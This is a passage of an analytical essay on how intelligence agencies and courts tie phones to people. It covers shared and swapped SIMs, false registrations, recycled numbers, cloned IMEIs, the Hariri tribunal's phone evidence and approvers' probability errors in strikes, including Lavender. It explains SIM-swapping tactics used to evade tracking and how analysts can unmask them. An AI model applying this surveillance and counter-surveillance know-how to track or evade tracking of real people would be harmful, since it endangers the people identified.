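The chance that somebody else has a man's phone during a strike depends on when the attacker strikes, as well as on how often he lends it. If he lends it for two hours a day, a strike at a random moment would find it with somebody else about 8% of the time. But an attacker who uses software such as "Where's Daddy?" waits until the phone returns to the man's home, and fighters in wartime are often away from home. Suppose a fighter sleeps at home two nights in ten and leaves his phone with his son for the other eight. The son takes it to work each day and brings it back in the evening. The phone then returns home every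 night, as the attacker expects, but the father is there for only 20% of the alerts. His records would look very regular, and an analyst might even take this as a sign that the phone had been attributed to the right person.

Nobody has published a rate for how often a tracked phone is with the wrong person. The Pakistani survey figures can't supply one, because they describe people who lack a phone in peacetime, and a fighter's son may have his own phone. B.'s account is the closest evidence from a war, but it concerns the share of Lavender's mistakes that happened this way, which doesn't give the overall rate.

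### SIM cards mixed in a bag

Some Taliban leaders knew that the NSA was tracking their SIM cards and swapped them on purpose. The former operator told The Intercept that at meetings they would, for example, put all their cards in a bag and mix them up, so that everybody left with a different one.

If *n* men draw their SIM cards at random, each has a 1/*n* chance of getting his own back. The expected number who do is *n* × 1/*n* = 1, however large the group. After a meeting of ten men, an agency that had attributed all ten SIMs correctly would on average be wrong about nine of them. If the men made sure nobody got his own card back, the agency would be wrong about all ten.

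If all ten are fighters, a strike on any of the SIMs kills a fighter, although perhaps a junior one whom nobody had approved as a target. Civilians are at risk when a SIM passes to someone around the group, such as a driver who takes one at the meeting or a cousin who later gets one as a gift.

Swapping SIM cards also leaves an obvious trace if the men keep their own handsets. If ten SIMs move among ten handsets in one afternoon, the IMEIs still show which handset each card is now in. An agency that recorded both identifiers could work out the new arrangement within hours. The trick therefore works best against analysts who follow only the SIM, and the operator said it did confuse them.

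He also said that some targets had as many as 16 SIMs associated with their identity in the High Value Target system, the US military's file on the people it was hunting. People who repeat this figure tend to treat it as evidence of how careful the targets were. It could equally mean that analysts had attached other people's SIMs to them. If each of 16 attributions had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be

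0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%

and on average 1.6 of the 16 SIMs would be in someone else's pocket. A file with more SIMs gives the agency more chances to find the man, but also more chances to find somebody else. Sixteen was the top of the range, so most targets presumably had fewer.

The only evidence for the bag is one anonymous man's account. Bryant supports the general point that targets became more careful with their phones, but he described them replacing SIMs and handsets and didn't mention mixing them. The account is believable because mixing them is easy and the men had an obvious reason to do it, but it doesn't show how many groups did it or how often.

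### SIMs in other people's names

A SIM can be registered under the wrong name from the start. A dealer may use an earlier customer's identity card to register a batch of SIMs, a father may buy SIMs for the whole family, or a man may ask a neighbour to buy one for him. The call records then show one consistent user, so an analyst looking for a change of user will not find one.

In 2015, Pakistan ran an unusually large check of SIM holders' identities. Over about four months, phone companies asked the holders of 103 million SIMs to come in and have their thumbprints checked against the national identity database. ProPakistani's *26 Million SIMs Blocked as SIM Reverification Drive Ends* (2015) gives the results as of April, near the end of the drive.

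| Result by April 2015 | SIMs | Share of 103 million |
|---|---|---|
| The holder verified the SIM | 77.1 million | 75% |
| The holder disowned the SIM | 16.7 million | 16% |
| Nobody had verified it yet | 9.2 million | 9% |

The middle row is the most useful. It covers SIMs whose registered owners came forward and said the SIMs weren't theirs. Of the 93.8 million SIMs that had been through the process, 18% were disowned in this way. If an agency had looked up the names on random Pakistani SIMs early that year, roughly one in six would have belonged to someone who said the SIM wasn't theirs. Some of those people may have been lying, for example because they had sold the SIM and didn't want to answer for it, but in that case somebody else still had it.

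Other totals for the same drive are larger. By the time the drive ended on 15 May, the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), had blocked about 27.5 million active SIMs, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA blocks 27.5m SIM cards as biometric verification process ends*. This includes SIMs whose real owners were ill or abroad, or hadn't bothered to verify them. Business Recorder's *PTA verifies 147.34mn SIMs* (2017) puts the number of blocked SIMs at 98.3 million, of which the companies later restored 14.98 million after the owners gave their thumbprints. This total is most likely higher because it includes SIMs that were already out of use. Neither total is a count of false names, and using 98.3 million as one would exaggerate the problem several times over.

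The 2015 figures give a reasonable picture of Pakistan's customer files in the years just before the drive, including the years of the SKYNET searches. They are a poor guide to the files now, because the thumbprint rule should have removed most of the registrations that dealers had made in other people's names. They also can't be applied to Yemen, Somalia or Gaza, where the rules, shops and identity papers are different.

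A thumbprint also doesn't stop people from passing SIMs on. ProPakistani reports that 30 million of the SIMs in the drive were registered to identity cards that had three or more SIMs with a single company. Some of those customers may have wanted several numbers for themselves, but many were probably registering SIMs for their families. If a father verified four SIMs in 2015, the government's record would correctly show him as the buyer even if his children were using three of them.

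Shared names can also link a phone to the wrong person, even when the customer file is correct. +972 Magazine's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative. Fighters and their civilian neighbours often go by nicknames made from their eldest sons' names. If an intercepted call mentions only a name, software that searches for a matching phone may pick the wrong man's, even if no one has sold, lent or lost a phone.

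### Reissued numbers

When a customer gives up a number, the phone company waits a while and then gives it to someone else. The new customer gets a new SIM, but people who knew the previous customer keep calling the number. If the previous customer was a militant, his friends' calls now reach a stranger, and an analyst sees that stranger as one hop from several suspects.

For the most detailed study of reissued phone numbers, *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, Lee and Narayanan (2021) obtained 200 of them from two US phone companies and monitored them. Within a week, nearly 10% had received sensitive calls or texts meant for a previous owner. The researchers call this a conservative count, and a longer test would have found more. They also cite a survey in which 72 of 195 people reported bad experiences with reissued numbers.

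The study also found that 215 of 259 numbers on offer to new customers (83%) had belonged to someone before and were open to at least one kind of abuse. According to Princeton University's page on the study, the 259 came from blocks of numbers that the researchers had already judged likely to be recycled. That sample suited their purpose, which was to learn what an attacker could do with such numbers, but the 83% doesn't show what share of all American numbers, or even of all those on offer, is second-hand.

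For an analyst, the yearly turnover is more useful. US companies disconnect about 35 million numbers a year, and Lee and Narayanan give a total of more than 860 million in use at the end of 2018. That is about 4% a year. Suppose soldiers capture a notebook with a militant's contacts in it, and the numbers are five years old. At the American rate, the share that a company would have disconnected at least once since then is

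1 − (1 − 0.041)⁵ ≈ 19%

so almost one number in five could by now belong to a stranger. Where most people use cheap prepaid SIMs the rate may well be higher. The 10% result doesn't transfer in the same way, because it counts sensitive messages, many of which in the United States come from banks, clinics and websites. A militant's friends may drop an old number faster than a bank does, or they may not have heard that he gave it up.

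Reissue should be one of the easier causes to catch. The number goes silent, then returns with a new SIM and usually a new handset, and the calls are to different people. Under US rules, the silence lasts at least 45 days, and at most 90 for ordinary customers. But an analyst can't always count on knowing the local rule. When Lee and Narayanan phoned the two companies 13 times each to ask how long they waited before reissuing a number, they got seven different answers from one and eight from the other.

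In Pakistan, the SIM drive could have caused a wave of reissues. ProPakistani wrote in 2015 that owners had 180 days to reclaim a blocked number before it went into a pool for resale. For SIMs blocked on the last day of the drive, that period ended in November 2015. If the companies kept to that limit, millions of numbers with years of a previous owner's history became available within a few months. They may not have kept to it, because Business Recorder reported in April 2017 that owners could still reactivate blocked SIMs by giving a thumbprint.

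The trace doesn't help an agency that has only the number. An informant's note, a captured contact list or an old report may give a phone number without identifying the SIM or handset used with it. The analyst then has no earlier SIM to compare with the current one, and can see the silence only if someone was collecting the number's records at the time.

### Second-hand and cloned handsets

When someone buys a used phone, software that groups records by handset joins the buyer's calls to the previous owner's, which is how Sami the baker got his record.

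When a phone is sold, the records at first look the same as if its owner had changed his SIM. Later calls and locations can help distinguish the two, because an owner with a new SIM keeps calling his family and sleeping at home, while a buyer has a different family and home. This works well when the handset goes through a market to a stranger, but badly when a fighter sells his old phone to a cousin who lives nearby and calls many of the same people every week.

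An IMEI can also identify the wrong phone even if no phone has been sold. Each handset should have its own IMEI, but some makers and repairers of cheap phones put the same one, known as a cloned IMEI, into many devices. *PTA Has Blocked 175,000 Stolen and Millions of Modded Mobiles Using DIRBS* (ProPakistani, January 2023) reported that the Pakistani telecom regulator's device registration system had found and blocked 880,000 cloned IMEIs, which people were using with 5.28 million phone numbers. The system had also blocked 29.56 million IMEIs that it classed as duplicates.

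5.28 million numbers ÷ 0.88 million IMEIs = 6 numbers per cloned IMEI

Software that treats each IMEI as a single handset would, on average, combine six numbers into one apparent user who keeps changing SIMs. The NSA's slides listed "excessive" swapping as one sign of a courier, so six strangers with cheap phones could together look like one courier. If one of the six was a militant, the software would also attribute his contacts to the other five, even if they had never met him or touched his phone.

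The average doesn't show how the copies are distributed. One IMEI could be in thousands of phones and most of the others in two or three, and some people will have used several numbers in the same cloned handset. The count is also a running total, so it doesn't show how many copies were on the network at any one time. The 5.28 million is about 3.6% of the 147.34 million SIMs that Business Recorder says Pakistan had verified by 2017, but the two figures are six years apart, so the percentage is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Since the regulator has blocked these IMEIs, the problem should now be smaller in Pakistan than it was in 2012. A country without such a system could have a much bigger problem, and its regulator wouldn't know.

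Call locations sometimes reveal a cloned IMEI. If the same IMEI is used for a call in Karachi and, ten minutes later, for one in Peshawar, at least two handsets share it. An agency that ran this test on its whole database could set aside the most obviously cloned IMEIs and rely on the SIMs instead. The test fails if all the handsets sharing an IMEI are in one town, which is quite likely when a single shop sold them.

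### Loss and displacement in war

War makes most of these things more common and harder to trace. An Israeli source, speaking about wartime Gaza, told +972 Magazine that "there is no way to rely 100 percent on the automatic mechanism that determines" whose number is whose. Human Rights Watch argues more generally that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person in a conflict zone, where people may have to change numbers or devices in an emergency.

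When a house is bombed, survivors use whichever phones still work. A brother may pick up a dead fighter's phone because it has the family's contacts and photographs on it. He calls their mother and the same cousins the fighter used to call, and when the family moves, he takes the phone to a relatives' house the fighter used to visit. Matching these calls and movements to the fighter's earlier pattern would strongly but wrongly suggest that he was still alive.

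Displacement makes it harder to match phones to people, especially by location. Suppose that before the war, 500 phones spent their nights in the cell around a target's home. When his old phone went silent, analysts looking for its replacement had 500 candidates to compare. Now he is in a camp where one cell serves 20,000 phones, so they have 40 times as many candidates. They can still compare contacts, but some of his old contacts are dead and others have new numbers. In peacetime, a sudden change of places, devices and contacts is one of the best signs that a phone has a new user. In a camp, it happens to nearly everyone in the same month. An analyst who treated every such change as a new user would lose almost every attribution, but ignoring all the changes would leave the false attributions in place.

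Old reference data makes this worse. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each of the evacuation map's 620 blocks, and its population figures were consistent with a census from ten years earlier. It also included population movements, so someone was trying to keep it current. Human Rights Watch connects the data with monitoring evacuations and estimating civilian harm, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to attribute phones. But an agency that used such a list to decide which family a phone belonged to would be matching people in tents to the streets where their relatives had lived a decade earlier.

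## How courts test who used a phone

In a criminal trial, defence lawyers can argue that somebody else had the phone, and the prosecution has to answer them. The biggest public test of this kind followed the bombing in Beirut on 14 February 2005 that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, and 21 other people. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022), prosecutors charged five men and relied mostly on phone records. Nobody arrested the men, so their lawyers had to contest the evidence without them. The judges ended the case against one of them, Mustafa Badreddine, after he died in 2016.

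In August 2020 the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted Hassan Merhi, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra. Well over 1,000 pages of their judgment deal with phone evidence (Traldi, 2020, *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Hands Down Historic Verdict on Hariri Assassination Charges*).

### From an anonymous SIM to a name

The prosecutors had records of every mobile call and text in Lebanon from 2003 to 2010, according to an earlier appeal decision by the Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2015). They picked out groups of phones that seemed to have been used in the plot and named each group after a colour. The Red phones, for example, belonged to the assassination team.

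The customer records were little help in identifying who used the phones. A trial-monitoring blog post, *During the beginning of September the Prosecution called various witnesses* (2015), reports a SIM seller's testimony that he made up the names, addresses and signatures on the forms. He also said that almost nobody with a prepaid line had it in their own name. A false name was therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy.

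The prosecutors compared each covert phone with phones whose users they already knew. If a man carries a secret phone and a personal one, the two should use nearby cells at similar times, which the tribunal called co-location. John Philips, the prosecution's expert, examined pairs of calls made at close to the same time on two phones. If both phones had used the same cell, or overlapping cells on different networks, they "could be co-located". If the cells were further apart but a person had time to travel between them, one person could still have used both phones. If there was too little time for the journey, the result was a "dislocation", which counted against the idea that one person used both.

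Two neighbours' phones would also use the same cells, so the judges gave extra weight to trips on which both phones left their usual area together. They also considered where each phone spent its days and nights. Philips would never state from cell data alone that two phones had one user. Andrew Donaldson, another prosecution witness, was willing to, but the judges said it was for them to decide whether the phones had one user.

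### Red 741 and Salim Ayyash

Ayyash's conviction depended on a phone called Red 741. The judges were "satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt" that he had one of the six phones the assassins used (The Algemeiner, *UN Tribunal Convicts Main Defendant in Hariri Assassination Case*, 2020). Without that phone, no evidence would have linked him to the attack, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Salim Jamil Ayyash, Hassan Habib Merhi, Hussein Hassan Oneissi*.

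The judges accepted the attribution mainly because of co-location. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the match between Ayyash and the phone on particular days and hours was strong enough to show that he had watched Hariri for weeks and taken part on the day of the attack. The surveillance made the match more informative, because a neighbour's phone might well be in the same place as Red 741 every evening but would be unlikely to follow Hariri around Beirut as well.

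The defence said Ayyash had gone to Saudi Arabia for the Hajj pilgrimage in January 2005. According to Naharnet, the prosecution replied that someone else had used his pilgrim's passport and that the phones attributed to him had stayed active in Lebanon. On its own, the second point assumes that Ayyash was using the phones, but someone else could have been using them if he was abroad. The prosecution's better evidence was contact with his wife, whom a stranger using his phone would have had little reason to call. It said that Ayyash had gone with her to the airport on 15 January, that she had travelled without him, and that he had kept in touch with her from Lebanon.

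The prosecutors never identified the users of the other five Red phones. The records gave strong evidence of what those phones were for, but that was not enough to identify who used them.

No higher court reviewed the attribution of Red 741. In 2021 a majority of the appeal judges refused to hear an appeal for Ayyash because the tribunal's rules did not allow his lawyers to file one while he was missing. He could have had a new trial if he had appeared, but he was still at large when the tribunal closed, according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023).

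### The dispute over Green 071

The trial judges accepted that Merhi used two phones, known as Purple 231 and the Grey mobile, but not that he used a third, Green 071. Green 071 was one of three phones in a closed network, and the judges attributed the other two to Ayyash and Badreddine.

Someone had registered the phone Green 071 with a false identity document. From 24 September 2004 to 7 February 2005 it made or received only 43 calls, all but two of them to or from Badreddine's phone. There were no calls to a mother or an employer that might identify the user, so the prosecutors had to rely on the phone's location. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon's two sets of judges disagreed about the same evidence.

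| Evidence about Green 071 | Trial judges, 2020 | Appeal judges, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs of calls that could fit one user, and no dislocations | Too few calls over too long a period | Good enough when combined with the rest |
| Three trips outside southern Beirut that matched Merhi's phones | Not decisive | Support a single user |
| Cells used by day and by night | No real pattern | The same home and work areas as Merhi |
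| Merhi's contacts with Ayyash and Badreddine | Given no weight | Agreed; at most he may have known the user |
| Fewer contacts and new locations after 20 September 2004 | A new user was possible but not proved | Agreed; the same user might have moved house |

The disagreement about the day and night cells came partly from a counting mistake. Donaldson thought the user of Green 071 worked near one cell and lived near another, as Merhi apparently did. The trial judges rejected this because they counted 11 of the phone's 20 uses of the "work" cell as falling between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. The correct number was six, or 30% rather than 55%. The appeal judges held that any reasonable court would have attributed the phone to Merhi.

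They were right about the count, but their conclusion is harder to accept. They found that the phone's activity was "consistent with" Merhi using it, then that this was the only reasonable explanation. How far the first supports the second depends on who else might have had the phone. Suppose that a neighbour who also worked nearby would avoid a dislocation in 95% of pairs. Treating the pairs as independent, the chance of 40 pairs without one is

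0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

For someone who lived and worked across the city and avoided a dislocation in only half of the pairs, the chance of seeing no dislocations would be less than one in a trillion. The absence of dislocations is overwhelming evidence against that person, but only moderate evidence against the neighbour. One of the three trips was to a village about 50 kilometres south of Beirut, where Merhi owned land. That trip makes most neighbours much less likely to have been the user, but not a relative or colleague who went with him.

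### What the 2022 appeal turned on

The appeal judges convicted both Merhi and Oneissi, but only partly because of phone attribution. Soon after the bombing, callers told Al Jazeera and Reuters where to find a video in which a man claimed the attack for a group that didn't exist. The prosecutors said Merhi coordinated this false claim and Oneissi helped carry it out.

The new attribution mattered a great deal for Merhi because the appeal judges decided that the Green phones had directed the whole operation, so using one of them tied him to its leaders. They also inferred his role in the false claim from the movements of the Purple phones and the fact that their users stopped using them at the same time after the attack.

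Oneissi's conviction depended on where the Purple phones had been that afternoon and what their users were doing, not on who had Green 071. The appeal judges found that the trial judges had misused an estimate of how accurate the coverage maps were and had accepted too wide a range of possible locations. They also found that the trial judges were wrong to distrust the cell records because of heavy network traffic after the explosion. Finally, they changed the legal test so that an accomplice had to know about the planned explosion, but not that Hariri was the target.

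### Measuring the strength of a match

The judges had to estimate how convincing a match was, and forensic scientists have tried to measure this. In work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Bosma, Dalm and colleagues compared two phones' records from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. on the same day (*Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns*, 2021). Wherever a record from one phone came directly after a record from the other, they calculated the distance between the two masts, the time between the records and the speed needed to make the journey. A statistical model scored each pair of records, and a second model combined the scores into one number for the day.

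The likelihood ratio is how common that number was among pairs of phones used by one person, divided by how common it was among pairs used by two different people.

In an invented example, 30% of same-user pairs and 2% of different-user pairs get a score close to the one in question, which gives a ratio of 15. If five people could have had the phone and all were equally likely before the comparison, the probability that the matching person had it is 15 ÷ (15 + 4), or 79%. With 200 possible people, it is 15 ÷ (15 + 199), or 7%.

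The researchers built the method using data from 18 of the institute's staff, who each carried three phones on different networks for at least a week. They also tested it on real records from 22 volunteers, 15 of whom had two phones. On average, the strongest ratio in favour of a single user was 57, and the strongest against was 1/78. A ratio of 57 would raise the two probabilities in the example to 93% and 22%. A day of records helps when there are few candidates, but it can't identify one man among all the people in a town.

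Bosma and colleagues don't give a simple percentage of wrong answers, because a ratio isn't a yes or no. They use a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises misleading ratios more heavily the more extreme they are:

cost if there was one user = log₂(1 + 1/ratio)

cost if there were two users = log₂(1 + ratio)

A ratio of 10 gets a penalty of 0.14 if the phones really had one user and 3.46 if they had two. The final score averages the penalties within each group, then averages the two results. A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. This method scored 0.47 on both the staff phones and the real records, which means it removed roughly half the uncertainty of someone who began at 50:50, not that it was wrong 47% of the time. It is hard to say whether 0.47 is good, because *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* examined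 136 publications and found no clear standard.

The average distance between the two phones, used alone, scored slightly better on the real records, at 0.42. A simple comparison that a lawyer can check may therefore be just as accurate.

The ratio applies only to the alternative the researchers tested, in which two people moved independently. They warn that two people who travel together would produce records very like those of one person with two phones. The comparison is much less able to rule out a brother than a stranger, as is also true when matching a new phone to an old one.

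The researchers argue that the method is cautious in criminal cases because suspects usually travel less predictably than office workers, which should make them easier to tell apart. That may be true of Dutch suspects but is unlikely to be true of displaced people in a camp. The study discarded days with less than 10 kilometres of recorded movement, and many people in a camp would never travel that far in a day.

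Some courts are wary of likelihood ratios. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in England held that experts should not use them for evidence other than DNA, because the underlying statistics weren't sound enough. Bosma and colleagues agree with the ruling's critics and argue that a match means little unless the court also hears how often it would happen by chance. The Green 071 dispute supports their argument, even if nobody could have calculated an exact figure.

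### Errors in Danish phone evidence

A court can weigh a match carefully and still be wrong if the records are faulty. In 2019 Danish police found an error in the software that turned phone companies' raw data into evidence. According to Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark*, the system linked phones to several masts at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart, and recorded the wrong locations for some masts and the wrong origin for text messages.

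The errors could have misled courts in either direction. A phone that seems to be in two distant places at once creates a false dislocation, which could rule out its real user. A mast recorded in the wrong place could make two separate phones appear to travel together. The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions* (2019) reports a defence lawyer's concern that the missing data might have included a location crucial to a case.

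Denmark's chief prosecutor stopped the use of phone data in criminal cases for two months, according to The New York Times' *Flaws in Cellphone Evidence Prompt Review of 10,000 Verdicts in Denmark* (2019). The authorities began reviewing about 10,700 cases and released 32 prisoners during the review. Those releases weren't findings of innocence, so 32 shouldn't be read as the number of wrongful convictions. By February 2021 reviewers had examined 5,000 cases and, in the Justice Ministry's words, found "no basis for continuation", according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021). Apparently they saw no reason to take those cases further. If so, errors in the phone data changed far fewer outcomes than the first headlines suggested, perhaps because most cases had other evidence.

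Lentz and Sunde (2021), in *The use of historical call data records as evidence*, date the conversion errors from 2010 to 2019. Defence lawyers could have challenged the evidence during that time, but a lawyer who sees only the converted data has little chance of noticing a fault in the conversion. A second analyst working from the same data would repeat the mistake.

The raw phone records in the Hariri case ran to billions of entries, so the judges admitted tables made from them instead. Prosecutors had to explain how they had made the tables. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, prosecution staff testified about the process, including how they checked one another's work and corrected errors. In a later case, a judge at another international court held that prosecutors had to give the defence the raw records in the formats they had received, but did not have to turn them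 all into searchable tables. Defence experts who wanted to check the conversion would have to repeat it themselves.

### Applying these tests in war

An army can't hold a trial before every strike. The Hariri verdict came 15 years after the bombing, and the judges had evidence from 297 witnesses. A commander who believes that a man is about to fire a rocket may have only minutes to decide, and waiting can also get people killed. This is a good reason not to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the laws of war set their own threshold. But urgency only affects how much proof is enough, and evidence that fits two people equally well still can't be used to tell them apart.

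In an invented example, a phone belongs to either Tariq, a fighter, or his brother Walid, a plumber. They live in the same house and both call their mother every day. Analysts have records of the phone at the house on 100 nights and of 100 calls to the mother. Each of these observations is equally likely whichever brother has the phone, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all 200 together. If the analysts began at 50:50, the records give them no reason to move. A commander who needs 70% and a court that needs 99% should both decline to conclude that the phone is Tariq's.

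Now suppose an analyst hears the user speak, and the voice is 20 times more probable if the speaker is Tariq than if he is Walid. The probability that Tariq is the user rises to 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. This is enough for the commander but not for the court. They can reasonably disagree about the strike, but both need evidence that distinguishes Tariq from Walid.

An intelligence agency may be able to get such evidence quickly by listening to a live call or watching the user from a drone, whereas the Hariri judges had to work from old records. The Israeli officer's call to Ahmad Turmus checked who had the phone within minutes. But the judges only had to decide who had used a phone during a past period. The agency also has to know who is holding it at the moment of the strike.

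## Why an approver cannot see a wrong attribution

An approver rarely sees the target and his phone together. Analysts send a file that may contain a name, a score or written summary, the phone's current position, and live video of a man at a house. The approver can question any of this, but the file can look the same whoever has the phone.

In an invented example, analysts have correctly attributed a phone to Idris, a fighter. He lives with his brother Musa, and tonight one of them has the phone.

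| In the file | If Idris has the phone | If Musa has the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Idris | Idris |
| Score, calculated last week | 88 out of 100 | 88 out of 100 |
| Summary | Six months of calls to two commanders | Six months of calls to two commanders |
| Phone's position | The family's house | The family's house |
| Live video | A man crosses the courtyard | A man crosses the courtyard |

Each row has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the file gives the approver no evidence of which brother has the phone. The analysts produced the first three rows before tonight. The position and video are live, but the brothers share the house and may look alike from a drone.

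The file would also look the same if the analysts had been wrong from the start and Musa had made all the calls. The summary would then describe Musa's calls under Idris's name, and the approver could not tell that the analysts had named the wrong man.

A longer file doesn't necessarily help an approver spot a wrong attribution. In Airwars's fictional case, an intercepted text from a SIM sets off an alarm, and software matches the SIM to a man called Christo. The analyst can look through Christo's social media posts, his online contacts and three camera sightings of him near an enemy base. All of that could be accurate even if Christo's cousin has the SIM and sent the text.

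The former JSOC drone operator told The Intercept that a strike confirms the phone was there but not "who's behind it, who's holding it". He doubted that Obama would have been comfortable approving strikes if he had known how easily mistakes could happen, and said of him that "all he knows is what he's told". The operator was guessing about Obama's state of mind, but anyone who approves a strike from a summary also relies on what they are told.

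### What a male voice adds

An approver who starts with some confidence that the named man has the phone can update it with a simple rule:

odds after a check = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the approver is 85% sure that the named man has the phone, which is odds of 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. An officer then listens to the phone's user and hears a man. The named man would always pass this check. If 70% of the other people who might have the phone are male, they would pass it 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. The odds rise to about 8.1 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

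A check with a ratio of 50 would raise the odds to 283 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. That is a demanding standard, because if the named man passes the check 95% of the time, only about one in 53 of the other possible holders can pass it.

Hearing the same man on ten more calls would not raise the 89%, because the first call already ruled out the women and the remaining men would all pass the same check again.

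Israeli officers described making almost exactly this check in Gaza. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, checking only that the target was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the army assumed that a female target was probably Lavender's mistake. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an examination of the expected civilian harm. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes this account.

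With the illustrative figures above, 850 of 1,000 marked phones would be with the right person and 150 with the wrong one. Of those 150, 45 would be with women or girls and 105 with men or boys. The check removes the 45, so the share of phones with the wrong person falls from 15% to 11%. The actual reduction may be smaller, because by B.'s account most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones passed to other men. If 95% of the wrong holders were male, the share would fall only to about 14%.

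The check also can't catch a status error when the civilian is a man, so a male civil defence worker using his own phone always passes. The officers' accounts don't make clear whether they listened to live calls or recordings, which matters because a recording can't show who has the phone two days later.

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army knew that so little supervision would miss these errors. One source said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so officers could proceed without being sure the machine was right about a particular man. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy might support that policy for a list as a whole, if one accepts the deaths it implies. But neither that figure nor a check that almost every man on the list will pass helps an officer with 50 names find the five that are wrong.

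### How confidence at each step hides the overall doubt

Suppose analysts are 95% sure that one person made the records. If so, they are 90% sure he is the named man; if he is, 90% sure he is a fighter; and if all of that is true, 90% sure he has the phone now. Suppose also that nobody doubts the phone's position. Each step sounds safe, but the probability that all of them are right is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69

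The other 31% would not all be strikes on civilians. If a brother sometimes used the phone, for example, the missile might still hit the intended fighter. But an approver who heard "high confidence" four times would probably be surprised that the whole case had almost a one in three chance of containing an error.

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's 1999 CIA book on intelligence analysis, suggests why people miss this. Many roughly average the probabilities when they should multiply them. The average of the four figures is 91%. If analysts added that the phone's position was 99% certain, the average would rise to 93%, while the true probability would fall slightly, to just under 69%. A file can therefore become more convincing as analysts add details that make it less likely to be entirely correct.

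Another shortcut is to treat something probable as certain. Offices that share the work can do this without anyone intending to. One analyst attributes the phone to Idris with 90% confidence. A second analyst then studies "Idris's calls" and a drone crew watches "Idris's house", but neither label shows the 10% chance that the attribution is wrong.

Words such as "likely" make the doubt even harder to see. Heuer describes an analyst who wrote in an article that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and meant about a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought it meant about 80%, and they believed they agreed until someone asked them for numbers. If an analyst and an approver differ this much over "probably his phone", the approver may approve a strike that the analyst would have advised against.

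People also tend to stay too close to the first number they see. In one experiment Heuer cites, people estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. Those who started from an arbitrary 10% gave an average answer of 25%, and those who started from 65% gave an average of 45%. That was a classroom exercise, but an approver who first sees a score of 88, or who is renewing an authorisation that a predecessor signed 60 days earlier, may be at similar risk.

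Even rough probabilities would show an approver which claim is weakest. If a strong check raised confidence from 90% to 99.6% that the named man had the phone, the overall probability would rise only from 69% to 77%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about who he was and what he did, and another check on the phone's current holder would not reduce it. However, nobody can really measure whether an attribution is 90% or 80% likely to be right, and a false number could make an approver overconfident.

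### Two sources from one phone

A second source traditionally protects against a bad report. The former operator told The Intercept that a US strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but both often involved data from the NSA. He said JSOC had almost no human sources in Yemen, so all its strikes there relied on the phone's signal and the drone's imagery for confirmation.

A radio receiver and a camera can check each other on some points. If the signal points to a house and the camera shows an empty field, something is wrong with the position. But the camera cannot independently confirm who has the phone, because the crew uses the signal to aim the camera. If Musa has Idris's phone, the camera will show Musa, and the crew will see a man where they expected one.

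The rule for combining two sources, A and B, is

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given what A has already shown

Suppose two sources each have a likelihood ratio of 10 on their own, and the approver starts with a 50% probability that the attribution is correct. If the sources are independent, their combined ratio is 100 and the probability rises to 99%. If the second source only repeats the first, its ratio is 1 once the first is known, and the probability rises only to 91%. An approver who treats the repeated source as independent will think the risk of error is 1% when it is 9%.

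Adding a human source to phone data doesn't always provide independent evidence. Before the strike that killed Zabet Amanullah, a detainee said that the phone was Muhammad Amin's, and the analysts' map of its calls seemed to confirm this. But the map would have shown the same contacts whatever the detainee had said. An informant's word supports an attribution only if he knows something about the man that he didn't learn from the phone or from the people asking about it.

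Call records, a travel history, a list of contacts and a live position are four kinds of information, but all four can come from one SIM. The White House's reply to The Intercept, that it used "a variety of sources and methods", could therefore be true of every strike, and an approver could still miss a wrong attribution. It would be more useful for the approver to ask how much of the file would still point to the named man if the phone belonged to someone else.

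The operator's account has limits too. He estimated that signals intelligence had triggered almost 90% of the high-value operations he worked on in Afghanistan, but the people who approved those operations may also have had reports from informants that he never saw.

He also said that when he questioned poor intelligence, the usual answer was that JSOC would not spend millions of dollars pursuing someone unless it was certain this was the right person. This is another kind of false corroboration. JSOC spent the money because it believed the identification, so the spending can't be evidence that the identification was right.

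### How analysts misread an aid worker's day in Kabul

The best public evidence of how a strike team misreads behaviour comes from a case where the team followed a car rather than a phone. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone destroyed the car, a white Toyota Corolla. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

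Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings as execution errors, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs.

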